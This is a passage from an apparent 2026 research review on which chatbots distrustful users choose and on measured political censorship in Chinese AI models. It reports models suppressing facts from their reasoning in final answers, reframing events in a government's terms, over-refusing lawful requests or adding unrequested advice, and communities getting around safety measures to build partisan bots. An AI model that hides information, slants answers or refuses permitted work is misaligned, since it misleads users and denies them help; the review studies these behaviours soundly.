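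These are averages, but they limit how many of the participants who didn't trust officials could have trusted their chatbot. The share was at least 42% (30 of every 72), if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, and at most 81% (58 of 72), if nobody trusted both. So many people who don't trust officials do trust a chatbot, at least among those who join online discussions about AI. Participants also trusted the companies that make chatbots less than the chatbots themselves, so someone who resents big technology companies may still be comfortable with ChatGPT.

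It is less clear whether people trust chatbots more than the news. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and asked each how much they trusted six sources of information on two of six topics. Of those asked about elections, 63% trusted chatbots at least somewhat. On every topic, respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television but less than experts and online search. People who prefer a chatbot to a newspaper may therefore still trust experts.

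By contrast, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found in its international survey that 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. In Britain, 6% trusted news from chatbots, according to Press Gazette (2026).

Part of the gap between 63% and 6% comes from who answered. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys, and 93% of their sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of people in Britain in an Ipsos poll they cite. Chatbot users are much more trusting than non-users. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, 44% of users trusted chatbot news, compared with 17% of non-users. But the questions must also have mattered, since even those non-users were more trusting than the British public as a whole. Enock and Margetts asked about information in general,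 and most of their 63% chose "somewhat". Only 16% trusted chatbots "very much" on elections.

*From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the week before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election. It found that 71% of respondents never used chatbots for anything to do with the election, while 7% used one to help decide how to vote. Nearly a quarter considered AI more reliable and less biased than other sources, which Luxton and colleagues see as a sign of disillusionment with mainstream media. But only 13% thought AI's political information was very or completely accurate, and 40% thought it was biased, so some of those who rate AI above other sources must have a low opinion of both. Users' main reasons for choosing AI were practical, with 44% saying it was faster and 36% saying it was easier.

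Reuters Institute data suggest that distrust of the media may affect how people use chatbots. Using them to judge whether a news source is reliable was especially common in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. Using chatbots for news is also more common on the far left (16%) and far right (15%) than overall (10%), but people in both groups tend to be more interested in news, which explains at least some of the difference.

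### Reform UK supporters

The best evidence on an anti-establishment audience comes from Britain, where supporters of Reform UK are a reasonable stand-in. The research organisation More in Common found that three-quarters of them are dissatisfied with the state of democracy and that they deeply mistrust politicians of every party. Half think scientists conspire with politicians and businesses, compared with 27% of the public, according to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not 'on their side'*. Reform is also in opposition nationally, so its supporters don't have their own party in government to trust.

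*How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) surveyed 2,137 British adults about where they get political information. Among Reform supporters, 23.9% named chatbots, compared with 22.2% of Labour, 21.8% of Conservative, 21.4% of Liberal Democrat and 14% of Green supporters. Reform supporters also trusted political information from AI the most, and Green supporters trusted it the least.

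Reform's lead in use is too small to be meaningful, because even with 500 supporters of each party in the sample, a gap of less than about five points could easily be chance. Only the Greens clearly differ from Reform. Labour voters lead in general AI use, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*.

Enock and Margetts found a similarly modest political effect. They placed people on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), and each ten points to the right raised the odds of trusting chatbots on elections by about 11%. A 40-point difference would raise the chance of trusting them from 58% to roughly 68%. Weekly use of chatbots mattered far more, at least tripling the odds. Being right-wing isn't the same as distrusting institutions, and the survey had no question about trust in government.

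The British surveys contain no evidence that people hostile to the establishment avoid mainstream AI. In Yousefi and colleagues' survey, 75.9% of respondents used ChatGPT, compared with 29.7% for Gemini and 27.2% for Copilot. The article doesn't break these figures down by party. But if Reform supporters made up a quarter of the sample and only half of them used ChatGPT, about 85% of everyone else would have to use it. A 35-point gap would be surprising, given how similar the parties' supporters were on everything else the survey measured.

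### Republicans and independents in the United States

American conservatives distrust the news far more than they distrust AI companies. Only 15% of right-leaning Americans trust the news, compared with a quarter of all Americans, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Axios (2026) reports that Republicans trust most AI companies more than Democrats do. OpenAI's reputation score is now 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024.

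That change coincided with a change of president, as did a shift in opinions about regulation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Since 2024, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has fallen from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats has risen by 20 points to 74%. Republicans in 2026 are therefore a poor proxy for people who distrust authority, much as Fidesz voters were while their party governed Hungary.

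Independents may be a better proxy for anti-establishment people, though many of them are uninterested in politics. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party. The next table adds figures from two other polls, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) and one by Navigator Research.

| Measure | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
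| Use any chatbot | 49% | 50% | Not given | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 53% | 65% | Not given | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Very unlikely to ask AI about candidates this year | 54% | 60% | 68% | Caucus AI |
| Favourable minus unfavourable views of AI | +17 | +2 | −8 | Navigator Research |

Independents are the least enthusiastic about AI on both measures that include them. If this reflects a general suspicion of institutions, it fits the idea that distrustful people reject new products as well as established authorities. Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans who don't use chatbots most often cited lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Some of the most distrustful people may therefore use no chatbot.

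### Who uses Grok

Grok is the best-known chatbot with an anti-establishment image. Elon Musk's company xAI develops its models and offers the chatbot through his social network, X. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) tested Grok in 2024, when it had a "Fun Mode" that described itself as "edgy" and showed posts from X next to its answers. For Americans, Grok is the obvious domestic alternative to both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

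Few Americans use Grok. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 8% of adults use it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026) reports that men are almost three times as likely as women to use Grok (11% and 4%). Even if every Grok user belonged to the most distrustful quarter of the population, only about a third of that quarter would use it.

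People can use Grok without giving up ChatGPT. The shares of adults who use each of the seven chatbots on Pew's list add up to 116%, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has tried more than two.

Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (2026) reports that between January and May 2026, active use of Grok rose by three points among AI users earning less than $50,000 and by four among those without a college education, but fell by seven among those earning over $100,000. People increasingly associated Grok with chatting out of boredom and planning trips, and less with researching a topic, where it had held an advantage. If people were going to Grok for facts they thought other chatbots concealed, its reputation for research should have held up better.

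People's opinions of Grok seem to depend more on their feelings about Elon Musk than on the product. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions about AI from 1,087 Americans. Those with an opinion of Grok mostly liked or disliked it according to what they already thought of Musk, its owner. Most respondents knew too little about AI companies to tell them apart, so probably few people choose a chatbot as a political statement.

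Some respondents admired Anthropic for standing up to authority by refusing to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. One woman from Ohio said she didn't want "an AI maker that will bow down to anybody". These few quotations don't show how many people feel this way, but the praise came from respondents in both parties. Someone who distrusts the government might therefore see Claude as the rebel, particularly since the Pentagon uses Grok.

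Grok has a bad reputation in Britain. The polling company YouGov gave it a score of −22.4 for general impressions, compared with an average of −1.2 for AI brands. Yousefi and colleagues found that it was the least trusted source of political information among the AI products they asked about, with 32.8% of people calling it extremely untrustworthy. Reform supporters may like it more than other people do, but a Briton who switches from ChatGPT to Grok is still using an American model.

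### Gab and chatbots built by conspiracy communities

Smaller groups have their own chatbots. Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, offers one, and FitzGerald and colleagues mention concern that conspiracy theorists are getting around safety measures to build bots that amplify their theories. Pew's list of seven brands includes neither these chatbots nor DeepSeek, so its survey can't show how many people use them.

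Training a capable model from scratch costs far more than most anti-establishment communities could afford. A cheaper way to make a chatbot that shares a community's politics is to give an existing model hidden instructions or train it a little further on the community's own texts. Qwen is among the most popular open-weight models available for this in 2026, along with Llama and Mistral's models.

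A chatbot with patriotic American branding could therefore run on Chinese weights without its users knowing. How much of the original model's outlook they encountered would depend on what the builders changed. Outsiders could find out whether this is happening only by getting the builders to name their base model or by comparing the bot's answers with those of likely candidates. A survey of users wouldn't reveal it, because people who distrust China would sincerely report using an American chatbot.

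### How chatbots answer conspiracy theories

Someone who believes that the authorities are hiding the truth might switch chatbots to find one that agrees. In November 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues tested how easily a person could find such a chatbot by asking seven chatbot versions from five American companies about nine conspiracy theories. Five of the theories were old, such as the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, and four were about recent events, such as the claim that Democrats created Hurricane Milton.

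The researchers wrote the questions as a "casually curious" person might. Some were neutral, and others were worded as if the theory were true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" Three team members then categorized the answers, partly by whether the chatbot showed empathy with the person asking.

The safeguards varied widely between chatbots and between conspiracy theories. Companies seemed to have taken the most care with racism, national traumas such as 9/11 and well-established political issues. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that bluntly refusing to answer a question may do nearly as much harm as endorsing the theory, because people who already suspect a cover-up can take the refusal as confirmation.

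These results are now two years old, and X removed the Fun Mode button a month after the test. The study also didn't include a Chinese model. *Conspiracy and Populist Bias in AI*, a conference paper by Olivas Osuna, compares the Chinese model DeepSeek with ChatGPT, Grok, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The chatbots largely rejected theories about the "deep state", COVID-19 and the "Great Replacement" of white populations. They disagreed more about populist leaders, especially those of countries that Western media seldom cover.

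If that holds for current versions, a believer in the deep state has little to gain by moving from ChatGPT to Grok or DeepSeek. A foreign model may answer more freely on some domestic controversies, but it doesn't endorse the theories most common in conspiracy communities. Believers who want agreement would do better with a bot built by their own community.

### Disputed claims about elections

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, questioned six models about elections in ten American states. The models were GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and one each from Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five adversarial ones about past controversies or disputed claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish, for a total of 400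 prompts per model and 2,400 altogether.

ISD assessed whether the answers were accurate and up to date, how well they handled unverified claims, what sources they cited, and whether Spanish speakers got worse answers. The 100 adversarial prompts per model are the most relevant to anti-establishment users, because these users are more likely to ask whether an election was stolen than when the polls close. Earlier ISD research found that hostile actors can influence chatbots' answers by targeting topics with little authoritative information.

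Another audit suggests that the popular American chatbots handle elections badly. The company Forum AI had experts judge more than 12,500 answers about news and current events from four of the most-used chatbots in the United States. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of those experts, reports that about 90% of the answers about the midterm elections had a material flaw, such as a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Through such citations, people can get a foreign government's account of events from an American chatbot.

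*Grok Chose Reform*, a Substack post, reports that a researcher asked five chatbots for advice before the British local elections. All of them declined to recommend a party at first, but after one more prompt Grok recommended Reform UK as the best choice for voters who wanted "a sharp break from the status quo". One conversation can't establish that Grok favours Reform, and a chatbot with any politics could describe an insurgent party this way.

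### The market leader, a rebel or a foreign model

ChatGPT is the most likely choice for anti-establishment users in Britain and the United States, because it is far ahead in general use and the political differences found in surveys are small by comparison. The market research company EMI Research Solutions found that familiarity with ChatGPT was almost the same among Republicans (42%) and Democrats (43%). Grok probably appeals to a minority, especially people who like Musk, and many of them probably use ChatGPT too.

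Nothing in these surveys suggests that distrustful people prefer Chinese models, but the surveys could easily miss a small group that does. Pew didn't ask about DeepSeek, and Chinese services received only 4.4% of American visits to chatbot websites in 2025. A sample of 5,000 people might include a couple of hundred users of these services, too few to say much about their politics.

Researchers who test whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories could learn whether believers choose different chatbots from everyone else by adding a question about which ones participants use. *Just the Facts* (2026), for example, already records what participants believe, whom they trust and how often they use AI tools "such as ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion". Without data on which chatbots they use, the best guess is that most conspiracy believers use OpenAI's models, although many of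 them say they distrust the AI industry.

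## Political censorship in Chinese models: how it gets in and how large it is

The best evidence for the second of the four links, that a foreign model's dispositions differ, concerns political censorship of subjects sensitive in China. Measured refusal rates range from 2% to 86% because researchers have tested different models with very different requests.

### What the Chinese rules require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) ban subversive and separatist content. These rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would allow a company to censor its Chinese chatbot and publish an uncensored model for everyone else. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also have users in China, and it is cheaper to build a single model for both markets.

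Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed this filing in 2024. A company that later discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report it. The rules call for changes to the model itself as well as filters around it.

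The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, checks that companies comply. Pan and Xu quote it as saying that, during a campaign that began in April 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets the numerical requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it. Before collecting text from a website or other source, a developer must check a random sample, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer repeats this check after collecting the text, then filters all of it with keywords, classification software or human reviewers.

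During training, the developer must treat safety as one of the main measures of a good answer. The standard suggests testing the model on questions likely to provoke forbidden answers and training it further on human-labelled examples. In the finished model, at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 listed risks.

This 90% requirement applies to the model's raw output, before other software processes it, so a company can't meet it by adding a filter to an uncensored model. If companies follow the standard, at least some of the censorship has to be in the weights.

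The standard also limits refusals, so a company can fail by refusing too much. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out forbidden content, and must answer all others. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that summarises the standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should refuse and at most 5% of 300 legitimate ones. For a borderline question, such as how China regulates the internet, the safest response is to answer but leave out the forbidden part. This gives companies a reason to prefer soft censorship to hard censorship, though there is no direct evidence that it has influenced how they train their models.

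It is also unclear how strictly the authorities enforce these rules. The American research centre that translated the standard doubts that the tougher measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Where hard and soft censorship arise

Training data mostly produce soft censorship. Pan and Xu point out that decades of online censorship have left Chinese text with little information about protests and other collective action. A model trained on almost nothing about a protest will probably leave it out, invent details or repeat the official account.

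Chinese censorship affects Western models too, because their developers also train on Chinese text. The *Nature* study that Osmonbekov describes examined CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models, and found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American companies' models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that was 91% accurate at telling sanitised Chinese text from other text, and found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested.

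Alignment can produce both kinds of censorship, because a developer can train a model to refuse a request or to answer it in approved terms. ChinaFile reports that researchers at the China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the points it would follow when describing China's international reputation. One was "Avoid any negative or critical statements". Models can make up such lists, so this is only weak evidence of how Alibaba trained Qwen3.

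Filters on a hosted service mainly produce hard censorship. Some block the question before the model can answer, while others, like the one in the DeepSeek app, delete an answer that has already begun to appear. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes erased the whole conversation and told the user to change the subject. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked Qwen3 Max "When is Taiwan's National Day?" through its programming interface and received an error message. Such an error almost certainly comes from a filter, but a polite refusal is harder to trace because the model could have learned it in training.

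### Comparing models on a list of sensitive questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Most of the models date from 2023.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that lacked the key facts. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no worse than the American models.

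One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. It may have invented this because its training data contained so little about him. If so, censorship caused the answer even if nobody trained the model to give it.

Chinese models might also refuse more because they are less capable or because their developers have different customers in mind. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that the censored Chinese search engine Baidu covers. Chinese and American models differed much less on these, so weaker technology can't explain all of the difference in refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the rules took effect, but its academic origins may explain its lower refusal rate just as well.

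### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can look for content that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. In February and March 2025, they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China. As a control, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

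R1 returned an error or a blank response for 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), its reasoning contained keywords from the topic but its answer contained none. Neither happened with the control topics. Most of these 72 topics concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Qiu and colleagues found no such cases among topics about technology or the environment.

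They treat the 72 answers as soft censorship, but some may be ordinary refusals, since "Sorry, I can't discuss that" wouldn't contain any keywords either. An answer that repeats the keywords but leaves out the important facts would pass the test, so the 11.1% could be too high or too low.

Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's answers were less likely than V3's to contain words such as "oversight" and "transparency", and more likely to contain words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weaker evidence, because V3 may write in a different style. R1's answers were also less likely to contain "dimension" and "core", which have no obvious political meaning.

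Neither method can detect facts that are missing from both the reasoning and the answer. If R1 never learned about an event, its reasoning and answer will both omit it.

### The same request set in different countries

Politically sensitive questions may also be harder, more obscure or more dangerous to answer than ordinary ones, and a model might refuse them for any of these reasons. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, which compared 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusals between four Chinese and four American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four gave a result at least that large, and the difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

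Their main experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. An "ordinary citizen" asks for help with a lawful, non-violent activity concerning one of 18 policies, and the researchers vary three things:

- **The place.** A request about tax reform, for example, names Suzhou and Chongqing in China, Toronto and Vancouver in Canada, or the invented towns of Pinehill and Lakeside.
- **The potential for collective action.** The citizen wants either to organise other people, for example in a petition, boycott or strike, or to research and write something alone.
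- **The political side.** The citizen either supports or opposes the government's policy.

This makes 216 political requests of about 55 words each. The researchers added 12 non-political ones, such as organising a charity book drive.

Only the city names and the word for the government change between versions of a request. If a model helps with a petition in Toronto but refuses the same petition in Suzhou, the refusal can't be due to caution about petitions in general or not knowing how to organise one. The invented towns also show whether a model reacts to real foreign places in general. Even a long list of sensitive questions can't rule out these explanations.

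The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They refused the following shares of the political requests in English:

| Request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in another real country | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |
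| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Working alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Changing a request's setting from another country to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. For example, Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the city was Chinese, it declined to help and pointed the user to official channels.

The American models also refused more often when the request was about China, by 23 points. This may reflect caution about the user's safety, since organising a protest in China can be dangerous. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of the 62 points may therefore not be political censorship. The 39-point difference between the two effects is a more cautious estimate of what is peculiar to the Chinese models.

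The results on collective action fit earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. Averaged over the three kinds of place, the Chinese models' refusal rates were:

| | Working alone | Organising other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposing the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

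The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help one person write against it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if censorship were about protecting leaders from criticism. Organising raised refusals by only 8 points for non-political activities such as the book drive, so it isn't the main reason for the refusals by itself.

The models were nevertheless stricter than this research would predict, since they refused 41.7% of the requests to criticise a policy without organising others. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the solo criticism as not mobilising anyone, so they could distinguish it from organising. Doubao refused to classify most of the requests about organising in China. The companies may be cautious because wrongly allowing a request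 harms them more than wrongly refusing one. Training against other kinds of harm may also have made the models refuse more political requests, or the training data may be the cause.

The figures for other countries matter most to users abroad. The American models refused none of the requests set in foreign countries, while the Chinese models refused about a quarter. A German who distrusts the government in Berlin and wants help organising a protest there would probably do better with an American model.

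The experiment measures whether models help with political activity, so a model that refuses to organise a petition might still explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by the provider's filter as refusals, so they can't say how much of the effect comes from the model's weights. The design also doesn't prove that Chinese law caused the effect, although it is hard to think of a commercial reason to help with petitions in Toronto but not in Suzhou.

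### Telling censorship from general caution

Some models refuse many political requests because they are cautious about politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. A model could do well by recognising propaganda, by avoiding politics or by avoiding China, so the study had to separate general caution from censorship.

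They therefore also asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics, and 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They worded each request in four ways, all in English. They counted a model as complying if its post made the claim without weakening it.

| Model | Uncontroversial facts | China-critical facts |
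|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Haiku's low scores in both columns suggest general caution. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, even to harmless posts. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote almost every harmless post but fewer than a fifth of those critical of China, so general caution can't explain its behaviour.

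Some of DeepSeek's 78-point drop may not be censorship. OpenAI's models also dropped, by 12 to 18 points, probably because a claim about mass detention is more contentious than one about the Olympics. Quelle and colleagues also didn't test equally critical claims about other governments, so a model that avoids criticising any government could look like one that protects China. The experiment by Liu and colleagues handles this better because it applies the same criticism to different countries.

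A filter in Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts sent to Kimi. Even if Kimi had written all the posts those prompts requested, it would have complied with only about 52% of the China-critical prompts, far below its 88% on harmless facts. So at least some of the censorship must come from something else, most likely the model's training.

GLM 5.2 dropped by 7 points, less than any of the OpenAI models. By this measure, a user who switches from GPT-5.6 to GLM would encounter no extra censorship, even though GLM comes from a Chinese developer.

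### From refusal to reframing

A falling refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean less censorship. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese models, one French and one American, all of which can read images. They used 200 pictures on subjects such as Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and ran the tests in Chinese and English. For some subjects they gave the model a name instead of a picture. They collected 21,708 answers, including those from tests with altered images.

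The researchers counted refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", in which an answer advances the Chinese government's account. One answer described tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a military parade. Another called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center". Such answers contain no apology or refusal, so software that looks for the usual refusal phrases caught only 4.6% of them.

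Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became rarer overall while state-aligned framing became much more common:

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median length of answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that censorship has moved from a form users can see to one they can't. This would fit a standard that penalises unnecessary refusals, but most of the change came before the standard took effect. Longer answers could also explain it, since the newer models write about four times as much and so have more room for an official phrase. The newer models are probably also better at recognising pictures, and a model that doesn't recognise the photograph of the man in front of the tanks can't give Beijing's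 version of the event. Comparing the four generations only on subjects given by name would help separate the effect of better recognition from that of a change in political training.

The measurement is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all the answers, and Yang and colleagues checked a sample against the majority view of three human experts. When Claude found state-aligned framing, the experts agreed 86% of the time, but it identified only 44% of the cases they found, so the true rates are probably higher than the published ones. The experts also often disagreed with each other, which is understandable when judging whether an answer "advances" an official narrative.

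Overall, 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers had state-aligned framing, compared with 4.0% for the two Western models. The gap was smaller in ratings by a second judge, GPT-5.5, and with so few models the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in percentage points was wider for sensitive pictures (18.4% versus 5.9%) than for less sensitive ones (3.5% versus 0.4%), which is stronger evidence that it is political.

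### Asking in Chinese or in English

Chinese prompts made state-aligned framing about three times as common in this study, and every model showed an increase:

| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Western models | 1.6% | 6.4% |

A Chinese model asked in English repeated Beijing's account about as often as a Western model asked in Chinese. Western models repeated it more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that training data are part of the cause, since Meta and Mistral don't have to follow China's rules on political content in models they offer outside China.

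The effect of language on refusals is less consistent. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, although the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Yang and colleagues found slightly fewer in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that setting a request in China raised the Chinese models' refusal rates by about 62 points in English but only about 20 in Chinese.

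Part of the reason is that, in Chinese, the models more often avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. They did this in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting these answers as refusals reduces the difference between the languages but doesn't remove it. The effect of collective action was almost the same in both languages (29 points in Chinese and 27 in English).

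In February 2026, Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. A model passed a question if it avoided phrases such as "province of China", didn't dodge the question and acknowledged Taiwan's self-government.

| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
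| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

Ko suggests that Chinese companies may deliberately train their models to spread Beijing's position to English speakers, because DeepSeek Chat, Kimi and an older Qwen model did worse in English than in Chinese. The evidence for this is thin, since Kimi's and Qwen's scores each differed by only one question between the two languages. For DeepSeek Chat, Ko reports a statistically significant difference (p = 0.046), but the test is unreliable when only four answers differ, and an exact version gives p = 0.125. Ko also asked the Chinese questions only in Traditional characters, not the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Traditional characters suggest that the user is from Taiwan or Hong Kong, and may have led DeepSeek to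 draw on Taiwanese sources.

The scores also partly measure agreement with Taiwan's position. A model could fail for describing the island's status as disputed, which may be why Mistral's model did worse than the Chinese company MiniMax's. The zero scores are stronger evidence of censorship. Qwen3 Max called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China", and R1 repeated Beijing's position in its reasoning.

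None of these studies tested models in Russian, Spanish or Arabic, the main languages in several of DeepSeek's strongest markets outside China. Results in English may not apply to these languages, because training data differs between languages and the developers may have put less work into aligning answers in these three.

### Why refusal rates range from 2% to 86%

The highest and lowest published rates measure quite different things:

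| Source | Models | Request | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | Comment on a censored topic, in Chinese | Error or blank response | 1.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven image-reading models | Describe a picture or introduce a subject, in English | Explicit refusal | 5.2% |
| Pan and Xu | DeepSeek | Answer a question on Chinese politics, in Chinese | Refusal or no response | 36% |
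| Quelle and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Write a post critical of China, in English | No post with the claim at full strength | 82% |
| Liu and colleagues | Four hosted models | Help with political activity in China, in English | Explicit refusal | 86% |

The estimates differ partly because the studies define censorship differently. If Qiu and colleagues had counted the 72 answers that dropped the topic, their rate would have been 13%, still well below the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, also in Chinese. Pan and Xu asked about dissidents and protests, while many of Qiu and colleagues' 646 topics were about the economy, education and culture, which are less likely to trigger a refusal.

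The task matters just as much. The models refused 1.4% of the time when Yang and colleagues showed them a picture of a sensitive subject, but 25% of the time when the researchers named the same subjects and asked for an introduction. Asking for help to organise people is more sensitive still, because it touches on what Chinese censors worry about most.

A model's overall refusal rate depends on the mix of questions it is asked. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China and 24% of those set in other countries. If only one request in ten had been set in China, their overall refusal rate would have been about 30%.

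These rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter censorship, because the researchers chose requests likely to trigger it. Seemingly harmless requests can also trigger it. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

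## Other differences in values between Chinese and Western models

Most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with Chinese politics, so if Chinese and Western models differ only on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, someone who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek will seldom notice a different outlook. Researchers have looked for wider differences by asking models to rate politicians, answer surveys about values and help with dangerous requests.

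### How four models rate world leaders

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener et al., 2025, Harvard's *Misinformation Review*) surveyed DeepSeek, Grok, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the French company Mistral in March 2025. The models rated six leaders' handling of the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment, each on a scale from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The study repeated the survey between 1,200 and 10,000 times per model.

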